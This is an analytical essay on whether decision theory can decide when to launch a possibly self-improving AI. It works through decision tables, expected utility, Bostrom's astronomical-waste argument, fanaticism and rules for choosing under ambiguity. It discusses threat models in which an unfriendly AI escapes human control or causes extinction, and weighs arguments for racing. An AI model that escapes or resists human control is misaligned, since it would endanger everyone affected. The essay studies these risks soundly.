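# Whether decision theory can settle when, or whether, to launch a self-improving AI

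## What the launch question asks, and what a decision problem is

The launch question is whether, and when, a developer should start or release an artificial intelligence (AI) that might improve itself beyond human control. The developer already has such a system, or something close to it, and can launch it now or hold it back while working to make it safe. During a delay, people go without whatever good the system would have done, some of them die waiting, and a rival may launch a system that nobody has made safe. Launching early could be far worse, because a system with the wrong aims might cause human extinction or something as bad. The disaster chance is the probability that a launch has such an outcome.

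Decision theory is the formal study of how to choose when the outcomes of one's acts are uncertain. Some writers see it as the obvious tool for the launch question, while others see it as a way to make guesses look rigorous. Both groups need a clear account of what a self-improving AI is supposed to be, and a definition of a decision problem strict enough to exclude some questions.

### Self-improving machines and friendly ones

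The worry is about as old as electronic computing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon surpass human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) supplied the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

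The version usually cited, Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, came six years later. It opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage tend to drop both the opening sentence and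 the proviso. With both included, the paper contains the launch question, because the opening sentence gives a reason to hurry and the proviso gives a reason not to.

Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the process in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little or no human work. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" come, but his argument supports only the claim that a better machine is possible at the next step. How far the process goes depends on the size of the steps. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements are made first. If every gain were half the size of the one before, an endless series would add up to only twice the first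 gain, whereas growing gains would have no such limit. They expected a fast rise, partly because spare hardware might be available when the software arrived, and partly because humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to produce a technological civilisation.

The older name for an AI that comes through all this with aims that are good for people is friendly AI; most researchers now call it aligned. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term for AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He meant outward behaviour, whatever the design inside, and he ruled out any method that relies on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, since such a method would fail once the AI outgrew it. The 2010 paper put the same idea in terms of motives, which must be benevolent and remain so under self-improvement.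 That condition is hard to meet because an AI that rewrites itself may make a million changes to its code in a row, and every one of them must avoid a catastrophic effect.

This is also why the question has a "before" and an "after". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the usual proposal, which is to make the AI want what people want before it improves itself beyond their power to control it. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that nobody will be able to shut down a bad first version, and so to avoid any error they could not recover from. Somebody else may be building such an AI in the meantime, and Yudkowsky and colleagues feared an arms race won by whichever competitor is most willing to trade safety for speed.

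### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision problem has four parts: a chooser, a set of acts, a set of possible states of the world, and an outcome for each act in each state. It is well-posed if someone can specify all four. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) give the standard notation in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The chooser picks an act from a set C without knowing which state in a set S is true, and a function w assigns a value to each pair of act and state.

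A simple version of the launch question fits in a small table. It relies on the generous assumptions that safety work always succeeds if it has time to finish and that a friendly AI can stop an unfriendly one launched later.

| State of the world | Launch now | Work on safety first |
|---|---|---|
| System already friendly, no rival about to launch | Benefits at once | The same benefits, later |
| System already friendly, rival about to launch an unfriendly AI | Benefits at once | Disaster |
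| System unfriendly, no rival about to launch | Disaster | Benefits, later |
| System unfriendly, rival about to launch an unfriendly AI | Disaster | Disaster |

One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that a chooser should discard dominated acts, but little agreement on anything else. Here neither act dominates. A developer who is certain that a rival is about to launch, however, keeps only the second and fourth rows, and launching now dominates. A developer who is certain that its own system is unfriendly keeps only the third and fourth rows, and waiting dominates. In both cases, the choice of which rows to leave out determines the answer. Dominitz and Manski warn against this error, in which a chooser lists too few states and so discards acts that should have been considered. A chooser must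 list the states before comparing acts, and decision theory offers no method for listing them.

Problems with the same table can still differ in what the chooser knows. In a choice under risk, the chooser knows the probability of each state, as a roulette player does. In a choice under ambiguity, the chooser can list the states, but the evidence does not justify a single probability for each. The term "ambiguity" comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, and the same condition is also called deep uncertainty or Knightian uncertainty.

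Game theory studies problems in which the outcome depends on the choices of more than one party. The table instead treats the rival's behavior as an event that happens or doesn't, like the weather. A real rival may speed up on hearing that the developer has paused, or may take the pause as permission to slow down. The probability of each row then depends on what the developer does, and the developer has to reason about what the rival expects the developer to do.

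Very little in the launch question has known probabilities, as roulette does. The closest is the background hazard, the yearly chance of death or extinction if nobody launches anything, but only the chance of individual deaths is backed by good statistics. Whether an untried system is friendly seems to be a matter of ambiguity, while predicting whether a rival will launch seems to be a problem for game theory.

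### Expected utility

The best-known rule for choosing is to maximise expected utility. Take an act, multiply the value of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here a is the act, p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the value, or utility, of the outcome of a in s. The sum runs over all the states, and the rule is to pick the act with the highest total.

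Even rough probabilities can help in comparing plans. Yudkowsky gives the example of people choosing between two plans. The first carries a 20% risk of extinction. The second has a supposed 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk of extinction. They prefer the second because it offers some hope of perfect safety, but its overall risk of extinction is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

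The case for maximising expected utility as a standard of rationality rests largely on two theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles with known probabilities meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility scale on which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts with uncertain results meet a longer list of conditions, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility, using a definite set of probabilities and a utility scale.

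Neither theorem determines which probabilities or values to hold. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and another who puts it at nine in ten can both satisfy every condition. Savage also meant his theory for what he called small worlds.

The launch table shows how much this leaves open. Score disaster as 0 and immediate benefits as 1, and let b, a little under 1, be the value of the same benefits after a delay. Let p be the probability that the system is unfriendly and r the probability that a rival is about to launch, and suppose that neither depends on the other or on the developer's act. Launching now then has an expected utility of 1 − p, and working on safety first has (1 − r) × b. Launching now wins if

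p < 1 − (1 − r) × b

Suppose b is 0.99. If r is 5%, the developer should launch only when p, the chance that the system is unfriendly, is below about 6%. If r is 30%, the cut-off rises to about 31%. A developer who puts p at 20% should therefore wait under the first guess about its rivals and launch under the second, even though its system is the same in both cases.

### Three tests

For decision theory to settle the launch question, the answer to each of these must be yes:

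1. Is the problem well-posed?
2. Can anyone supply its probabilities and values?
3. Do reasonable decision rules then agree on one act?

A decision problem can fail to be well-posed because nobody is able to make the choice. When Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, urged in 2000 that "we" give up certain dangerous technologies, Yudkowsky replied that the word implied a degree of social unity that humanity does not have. The same objection applies to any decision table in which "humanity" chooses between launching and waiting. Even if the arithmetic is correct, there may be nobody in a position to act on it. The acts and outcomes may also be poorly defined, if a launch turns out to be a long series of small steps, or if a machine cleverer than its makers does something the table doesn't include.

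For probabilities and values, the test requires numbers with grounds that other people could examine and accept. Yudkowsky, who has since changed his mind about racing, predicted in 2001 that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If he was right, safety work causes little delay and r stays small. But he based the figure on his own theory, before anyone had built either part, so a reader who doubted the theory had no reason to accept the figure.

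Values can be harder still, because b depends heavily on moral philosophy. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. Many of those people will die during a long delay, so b falls quickly. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, and a few decades' wait matters very little compared with the loss of every later generation. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory takes the chooser's preferences as given, even those that other people find unethical, so a developer cannot use it to choose between these two views.

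The third test matters because there is more than one sensible rule. Dominitz and Manski set out two others that need no probabilities, and they find nothing in the theory to rank any of the three above the rest. Maximin means picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In the launch table both acts have disaster as their worst outcome, so maximin gives a tie. An act's regret in a given state is the difference between the best outcome available there and the outcome of the act. Minimax regret means picking the act whose largest regret is smallest. With b at 0.99, launching now has a largest regret of 0.99, in the row where the system is unfriendly and no rival is near. Waiting has a largest regret of 1, in the row where the system is friendly and the rival launches first. Minimax regret therefore narrowly favours launching, while expected utility, with p at 20% and r at 5%, favours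 waiting by 0.94 to 0.80. If the rival is removed from the table, minimax regret also favours waiting, by a wide margin.

People disagree about where, if anywhere, the launch question fails these tests, and they hold roughly five views. The first is that the size of the future decides the matter, since so many people may live later that even a slightly smaller disaster chance is worth a long wait. The second is that nobody can justify a probability of disaster, so the choice needs rules that do without one. The third is the more radical doubt that a chooser cannot list all the possible states or outcomes, a condition called unawareness, and so cannot fill in the table. The fourth is that developers are in a contest, in which no single agent's choice determines what happens. The fifth is that no formula gives a developer the standing to launch, because the decision belongs to the people whose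 lives it would put at risk.

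## The view that the size of the future decides the matter

On the impersonal view, the worst part of human extinction may be the loss of every later generation. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how large that loss could be, assuming that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that an average star could support ten billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

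This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might bring forward or put back the settling of space by years or decades. Losing that future altogether would therefore cost far more than starting on it late. By his reckoning, a cut of one percentage point in existential risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years. (An existential risk, in his definition, is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.)

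The exchange rate is easy to check. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years, that each year of it is worth the same, and that humanity has a chance P of reaching it. A delay of d years that raises P by one percentage point breaks even when

(P + 0.01) × (1 billion − d) = P × 1 billion

If P is 99%, d is 10 million years. If P is 50%, d is nearly 20 million.

The result depends on giving distant years full weight. Bostrom thought it would hold with some discounting of the future, but it would not hold with much. Someone who values each year 1% less than the year before should accept a delay of only about one year for the same percentage point. The calculation also leaves out the risks of the delay itself. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity loses about a percentage point of survival every ten years, and would almost certainly not survive a wait of millions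 of years. For someone who cares about the whole future, these risks limit how long to wait, and the delay to future lives hardly matters.

Bostrom did not expect everyone to accept the conclusion. On a person-affecting view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each living person, a harm comparable to those of poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live long enough to share in the settled future, they also have a huge personal stake in its coming soon. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, whereas a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, should always choose safety. Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but according to a note in the online version, he put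 it off to limit the paper's length and might never do it.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky moved from wanting to hurry to putting safety first by a similar route, as he described in 2008 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In the late 1990s he wanted to bring about the singularity, the arrival of intelligence greater than human, as fast as he could. He accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity first, but he believed that if humanity survived until then, the new intelligence would be too smart to go wrong. If that were true, launching would carry no risk of disaster, only delay would do harm, and going at full speed would be correct.

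By 2001 he was working on the problem of friendly AI, but he still did not slow down. He had careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a basic mistake, though he later thought that the risk had never felt real to him. In late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 designs would have done if anyone had built them, and concluded that they would have been fatal. He decided to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a friendly AI. He still put the future above his own life, as he always had, but he no longer believed that nothing could destroy it.

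He adopted a stricter rule than Bostrom's. He would not go ahead until he knew "positively that the ground is safe", because a clever argument for stepping on a landmine doesn't stop it from exploding. Someone who maximises expected utility would not wait for certainty if waiting was also dangerous. In the comments under the post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that solved friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that arriving sooner has no value unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

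### One model, different launch dates

A small model shows how long this view tells a developer to wait. Let h be the yearly background hazard of extinction. Let the disaster chance start at p₀ and shrink at a steady rate r, and assume that a friendly AI, once launched, removes every other danger. If the developer launches after t years, humanity's chance of a good future is

P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

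The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. When the disaster chance stands at p, another year of safety work removes about r × p of it. The same year costs about h × (1 − p), since dying while waiting loses nothing in the cases where the launch would have failed anyway. The developer should wait while the gain is larger than the cost and launch when the two are equal, which happens at

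p* = h / (h + r)

Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% now and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, which makes r about 0.105. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the developer should wait about 38 years and launch when the chance of disaster reaches 0.9%.

A developer with narrower concerns would use a different hazard. A government that fears destruction in a war might put the yearly danger to itself at 1%. Someone who counts only the years lived by people alive now has to include ordinary deaths. The last row of the table includes them, on the assumption that each person has 40 more years to live without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one.

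| What the chooser wants to preserve | Yearly hazard while waiting | Wait | Disaster chance at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole human future | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| A government threatened by war | 1% | 17 years | 8.7% |
| Years of life for people alive now | 2.5% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |

All three choosers accept the same chance of disaster today and the same rate of safety progress, and all do the arithmetic correctly. They disagree about whose losses to count. Launching after 9.4 years gives humanity an 81% chance of a good future, and waiting 38 years raises it to 95%. But about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the shorter wait, and about three-fifths during the longer one.

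The differences also mean that better safety techniques can have a bad side effect. If a new technique cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 8%, the government in the second row will launch at once instead of waiting about eight more years. During those years, other people might have persuaded it to hold off until that chance was below 1%.

The model's results depend heavily on r, which nobody has measured well. If the disaster chance falls by only 1% of its current value each year, the first chooser should wait about 170 years and then accept a disaster chance of 9%. If safety work achieves nothing, the threshold rises to 100% and the developer should launch immediately, however dangerous the system. As long as the background hazard never falls towards zero, humanity will die out sooner or later without a launch, so under the model it is always best to launch eventually.

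### The case for going ahead from the same premise

That last result suits people who think the greater danger is that nobody ever builds such a system. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to develop, even if nobody is killed. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues, under the slogan "if no one builds it, everyone dies", that never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk.

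The reason for going ahead now is economic. According to wolajacy, AI progress is driven slowly by Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, and more quickly by investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. Much of AI's recent progress looks exponential only because spending has risen so fast, and investors who have been scared off are hard to win back. A pause would therefore probably turn into an AI winter, a long period with little money or interest, when only Moore's law would still drive progress.

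This argument against pausing works on the impersonal view only if a pause puts the whole future at risk, because a late start loses so little value. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% chance of disaster and that a pause would reduce it to 5%. Pausing is still better unless it also creates a chance of about 16% or more that nobody ever launches. An AI winter would delay a launch without ruling it out. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times, although the sums were tiny by present standards. If Moore's law continues, as wolajacy expects, a thirty-year winter would add thirty years of background hazard, or about three percentage points of risk at 0.1% a year. The argument is stronger if a winter would also halt safety work, because then the pause might never reduce the chance of disaster to 5%.

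Others who want AI developed quickly do not appeal to the size of the future. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If AI would cure diseases, he is probably right, and his point is a strong one on a person-affecting view. On Bostrom's view, a very small reduction in the chance of disaster outweighs those lives, and many people find this hard to accept.

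### Tiny chances of enormous value

Bostrom wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space would outweigh any effect on when it happens. On his lowest estimate, a billion years of settlement would include about 3 × 10²⁹ lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10¹⁸ would be worth some 300 billion lives, nearly forty times the number of people now alive. Even if they found no error in the arithmetic, few people would let everyone alive die for such a tiny improvement in the odds.

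Yudkowsky named this kind of problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. The story is almost certainly false. But unless the victim's doubt grows as fast as the number of lives threatened, the stranger can always name a number large enough that paying has the higher expected utility.

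Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it gives up any certain good, however great, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose a chooser is certain of a million good lives and is offered a 99.9% chance of a vastly larger number instead. Most people would accept. The offer is then repeated, each time lowering the chance by a thousandth of itself and multiplying the number of lives. After twenty thousand exchanges, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. To avoid fanaticism, the chooser must either refuse some exchange that offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk, or count every exchange as an improvement but deny that the end result is better than the start. Hayden Wilkinson has argued that fanaticism may be the least bad option, since the ways of avoiding it lead to judgements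 that are inconsistent or depend on remote events the choice cannot affect.

One reply is to put a ceiling on utility. If no future, however large, can be worth more than a thousand times the lives of everyone now alive, the mugger gains nothing by naming bigger numbers. But near the ceiling, extra lives add almost no utility. A chooser who was sure of one flourishing galaxy would turn down a million more to avoid a minute risk to the first. If the ceiling applies to all the value there has ever been, the worth of future lives also depends on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which is the kind of remote event Wilkinson had in mind. And the theory does not fix the height of the ceiling, so the chooser must still decide how much the future matters.

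*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a way to separate these cases from ordinary ones. It notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved, even if each life is equally valuable. The paper relies instead on stochastic dominance. One act stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. This requirement is much weaker than maximising expected value, and it need not favour a gamble that is attractive only because it carries a tiny chance of an astronomical prize.

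The launch model passes this test easily. If the only outcomes that matter are a good future and extinction, the act with the higher chance of a good future stochastically dominates the other, whether or not utility is bounded. Enormous numbers are used only to justify disregarding the people who die during the wait, and much smaller numbers would be enough for that. Waiting 38 years instead of 9.4 lowers a living person's chance of seeing a successful launch from about 64% to 39%, so about two billion of the eight billion people now alive would lose the benefit of it. If a future life counts as much as that benefit to one living person, the longer wait is better once the future contains about 14 billion people, roughly a century's births at the present rate. A disaster chance of several per cent is far larger than the probability in the mugger's story, so someone can reject fanaticism and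 still want to wait.

The objection is more serious for someone who doubts the impersonal view. Suppose a developer gives it a credence of only 1% and weights each moral theory by its credence. The longer wait is then better once the future contains about 1.4 trillion people, and on Bostrom's figures more lives than that are lost with every second of delay. A view that the developer thinks almost certainly false therefore determines the choice. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) counts this as fanaticism too, and compares several ways of combining moral theories. Averaging by credence and maximin are both vulnerable to it. Trimming off the most extreme evaluations before averaging gives some protection, and choosing the act with the highest median evaluation avoids the problem completely. But when there are only two theories, the median follows the more likely one, so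 a view with a credence of 49% would have no influence.

### Staking everything on one bet

Another objection is that the bet should be rejected even if the probabilities and values are right. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on each of a series of favourable bets. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. Staking everything on heads at each toss gives the highest average result, which after 20 tosses is 38 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the case of 20 heads, which has a probability of about 1 in 27,000, and in every other case the gambler loses everything. Kelly's rule is to stake the fraction that makes the money grow fastest in the long run, which here is a fifth of the gambler's current money on each toss.

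Most technologies are survivable bets of this kind. Leaded petrol and thalidomide did great harm, but humanity recovered and kept inventing things. A self-improving AI puts everything at stake, so on this reasoning a good average result is not enough to justify a launch.

Even so, few people would refuse to launch no matter how small the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a chance of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In the launch model, a developer with a 2% threshold acts as though the background hazard were about 0.2% a year. A 2% risk may be defensible once, but a civilisation that took it with each of 35 technologies would more likely than not go extinct.

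Kelly's rule fits a single launch poorly. It tells a gambler what fraction to stake, but a developer cannot stake only a fraction of humanity. It also assumes a long series of further bets. If a launch succeeds and the AI removes the other dangers, there is no need for another, and if it fails, nobody is left to try again. The economist Paul Samuelson objected more generally that the rule suits only people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. On a logarithmic scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the rule would forbid a launch with any chance of disaster. It would also forbid waiting, because the background hazard carries a chance of losing everything too.

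For a single launch, then, the developer can only compare one chance of ruin with another, as the model does. The warning about repeated bets applies if many developers each launch at a risk they consider acceptable. Fifty launches, each at the model's threshold of 0.9%, would carry about a 36% chance of at least one disaster.

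## The view that no probability can be given, so other rules must serve

The launch model requires a probability of disaster, as does every calculation of expected utility. Some people think nobody can give that probability for a new kind of machine. If they are right, a developer has to choose by a rule that works without it.

### Goertzel's 1% and Yudkowsky's reply

In January 2004 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested on a mailing list that people might disperse AIs widely through space. He wrote that it might be much easier to build an AI with a 20% or 1% chance of being friendly than one with a 99.99% chance. If so, a developer could make up for poor odds with many attempts.

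In *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe*, Yudkowsky (2004) first doubted that accepting poor odds saves much work, since a program with a 1% chance of being a working spreadsheet needs almost all the work that goes into a real one. He then argued that someone who could build only an AI with poor odds could not calculate its chance of being friendly, even to within a factor of ten. The calculation would need an exact criterion of friendliness, a list of every variable that affects it, and mathematics that works on badly assembled programs. This would take far more skill than building an AI with a 99.99% chance of success. He pointed out that NASA built and flew space shuttles, yet its estimate of the chance of losing one was badly wrong.

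Yudkowsky thought that a probability that doesn't come from a calculation comes from ignorance. He told the story of a man whom a television crew asked about his chances in Australia's new lottery. "50/50," the man said, "either I win or I don't." Persuading him to say 20% instead wouldn't help, because that number would only describe a mood, hopeful enough to enjoy but low enough to soften the disappointment. Yudkowsky also said that when people guess a range they are 98% sure contains the answer, the answer falls outside it 30% to 60% of the time.

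Yudkowsky's last two steps were about what a probability means. Being 95% sure of a sum means having some doubt about the answer, not expecting it to come out right 19 times in 20. In the same way, a 20% chance that a design is friendly expresses doubt about the design, and every copy shares that design. He compared Goertzel's plan to putting a lottery ticket under a hat and looking at it 20 times. If each look had a separate 20% chance of revealing a winner, the ticket would win 99% of the time, but looking again doesn't change the ticket.

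The point about copies is enough to defeat the dispersal plan, but the argument about skill proves less. An insurer who cannot build a house can still estimate well the chance that it will burn down, because many similar houses have burned. Yudkowsky's argument holds only where there is no such record, as with self-improving AI. It also does not rule out comparing the odds of different plans. In an essay the following month, Goertzel (2004) said he aimed to maximise the odds of a good long-term future, which required him only to judge which of two plans had the better odds.

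### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they think a developer can have one without deriving it from a program's code. They also think the developer can't avoid having one. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, takes this position in *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that argues against an acquaintance who claimed not to maximise expected utility. He argues that people must turn any kind of uncertainty into a degree of belief before they can act.

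Suppose, as in the launch model, that people now alive have 40 more years each without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, and that a failed launch kills everybody at once. If the chance of disaster is p, launching gives each person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%. Choosing whether to launch therefore means acting as if p were below or above that threshold, which doesn't require an exact figure. But Goertzel's two figures for the chance that an AI is friendly, 20% and 1%, fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Launching is worth 280 years per person at 20% and only 14 at 1%, so an error of the size Yudkowsky had in mind would change the decision.

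Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example suggests that a refusal does not always reflect a belief about p, contrary to the Bayesian reply. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. Either preference alone fits some belief about the second urn, but together they would imply that red and black each have a less than even chance there, which is impossible. These preferences come from a dislike of betting at unknown odds, not from a hidden probability. A Bayesian can call them irrational, but that is a claim about how people ought to choose, and it needs its own defence.

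Part of the disagreement is about what a stated probability is for. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distinguishes two norms in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Some people report their own beliefs directly, while others expect claims about unprecedented events to be framed so that people with different methods can engage with them. Yudkowsky has himself used rough percentages to compare plans. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a stricter standard to governments in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and complain that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". Doubts about such estimates don't justify launching, because they apply to a 1% chance of disaster as well as to a 50% chance.

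### Ranges in place of a number

Someone who can't give a single probability may still know the range it lies in. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this bounded uncertainty and distinguishes it from pure uncertainty, where the probability could be anything. A known range can be enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can adopt it without knowing more. Similarly, a developer who cared only about people now alive, and who knew that the chance of disaster was between 10% and 90%, could conclude that launching was better than never launching. Sunstein rejects treating all the possibilities as equally likely, the mistake made by the man with the lottery ticket, because by hypothesis there is no reason to think they are.

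Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that experts report two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose only three faces of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are known to lack one. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible faces.

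A single probability can hide a difference that matters to the decision. One expert might put 25% of their confidence in disaster and 75% in safety. Another might put 0.1% in disaster and 0.3% in safety, and admit to ignorance about the remaining 99.6%. If the second expert splits that 99.6% in the same ratio as the rest, both will give disaster a probability of 25%. Belief and Plausibility can be read as the lower and upper limits of the chance of disaster, though Lohn warns that this is not always legitimate when sources conflict. On that reading, launching is worth 1,050 years per person to the first expert and anywhere from 4 to 1,399 to the second, who therefore can't tell whether it is worth more than 40 years.

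The width of the range depends on what the chooser is willing to assume. Dominitz and Manski give an example in their work on whether AI can draw better conclusions than people from incomplete data. In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Contacting more people at the same response rate would not have narrowed the range. Pollsters narrow it by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as those who do.

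A developer who tests weaker AI systems is in a similar position. The results narrow the range for the chance of disaster from a self-improving AI only if the developer assumes it will behave like the systems already tested, and more tests of the same kind can't confirm that assumption. Dominitz and Manski call strong belief without a credible foundation "incredible certitude." They also warn against the opposite error, disregarding credible information, which they call nihilism.

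### Four rules and one table

Dominitz and Manski rank no decision rule above the rest. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a best rule are "rare and uninteresting".

Maximin and minimax regret, already applied to the launch table, need no probabilities. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 because he thought maximin, which is based only on the worst outcomes, was too pessimistic.

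Two more rules use a set of probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The chooser works out each act's expected utility at every probability in the set, keeps the lowest result for each act, and picks the act whose lowest result is highest:

choose a to maximise the minimum, over every p in the set, of Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

The maximality rule is more permissive. It excludes an act only if some other act has a higher expected utility at every probability in the set.

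All four can be applied to the choice between launching and never launching. The figures in the table are years of life per person now alive.

| Act | Safety is easy | Safety is hard | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Under maximin, the chooser never launches, because the worst outcome of launching is 0 years and the worst outcome of refusing is 40. Under minimax regret, the chooser launches, because a mistaken launch loses only 40 years, while a mistaken refusal loses 1,360.

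Suppose the chance of disaster lies between 10% and 99%. The expected utility of launching then ranges from 1,260 years down to 14, while never launching is worth 40 throughout. Under maxmin expected utility, the chooser compares 14 with 40 and never launches. Under maximality, both acts are permissible, since each has the higher expected utility at some probability in the range.

What maxmin expected utility recommends depends heavily on the upper limit of the probability range. If the limit is 97% instead of 99%, launching is worth at least 42 years and the chooser should launch. If it is 98%, the minimum is 28 years and the chooser should not launch. The rule is meant for people who can't settle on a probability, but to use it here they would have to set the upper limit to within a percentage point.

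Maximality avoids this, but it often gives no guidance. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that the rule is plausible and that the indirect effects of people's acts are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. If he is right, many rankings of which causes do the most good are in doubt, and so is the answer to the launch question.

### Waiting, and people not yet born

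A real developer could also work on safety for ten years and launch only if the work succeeds. The launch model gives people now alive a 2.5% yearly risk of death, so about 22% of them would die during those ten years. That reduces the value of a successful launch from 1,400 years per person to about 1,100. The state in which safety is hard must also be split in two, because ten years of work may or may not be enough. The new table assumes that the developer can tell whether the work has succeeded and that no rival launches first.

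| Act | Safety is easy | Hard, but solved in ten years | Hard, and not solved | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Work for ten years | 1,100 | 1,100 | 40 | 40 | 300 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Working for ten years dominates never launching, so the chooser can discard never launching, the act that maximin favoured before. Of the other two acts, maximin and minimax regret both favour waiting. Minimax regret has changed its verdict because launching at once can now forfeit 1,100 years instead of 40. That change depends on the middle column. A developer who left the column out, believing that ten years of work could only reveal whether the system was safe, would again find that launching had a largest regret of 40, against 300 for waiting, and would launch.

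The set of probabilities still doesn't settle whether to launch at once or wait. If the chance of disaster is 10%, launching at once is worth 1,260 years and waiting is worth at most 1,100. If the chance is 99%, launching at once is worth 14 years and waiting is worth at least 51. Maxmin expected utility favours waiting, and maximality permits either.

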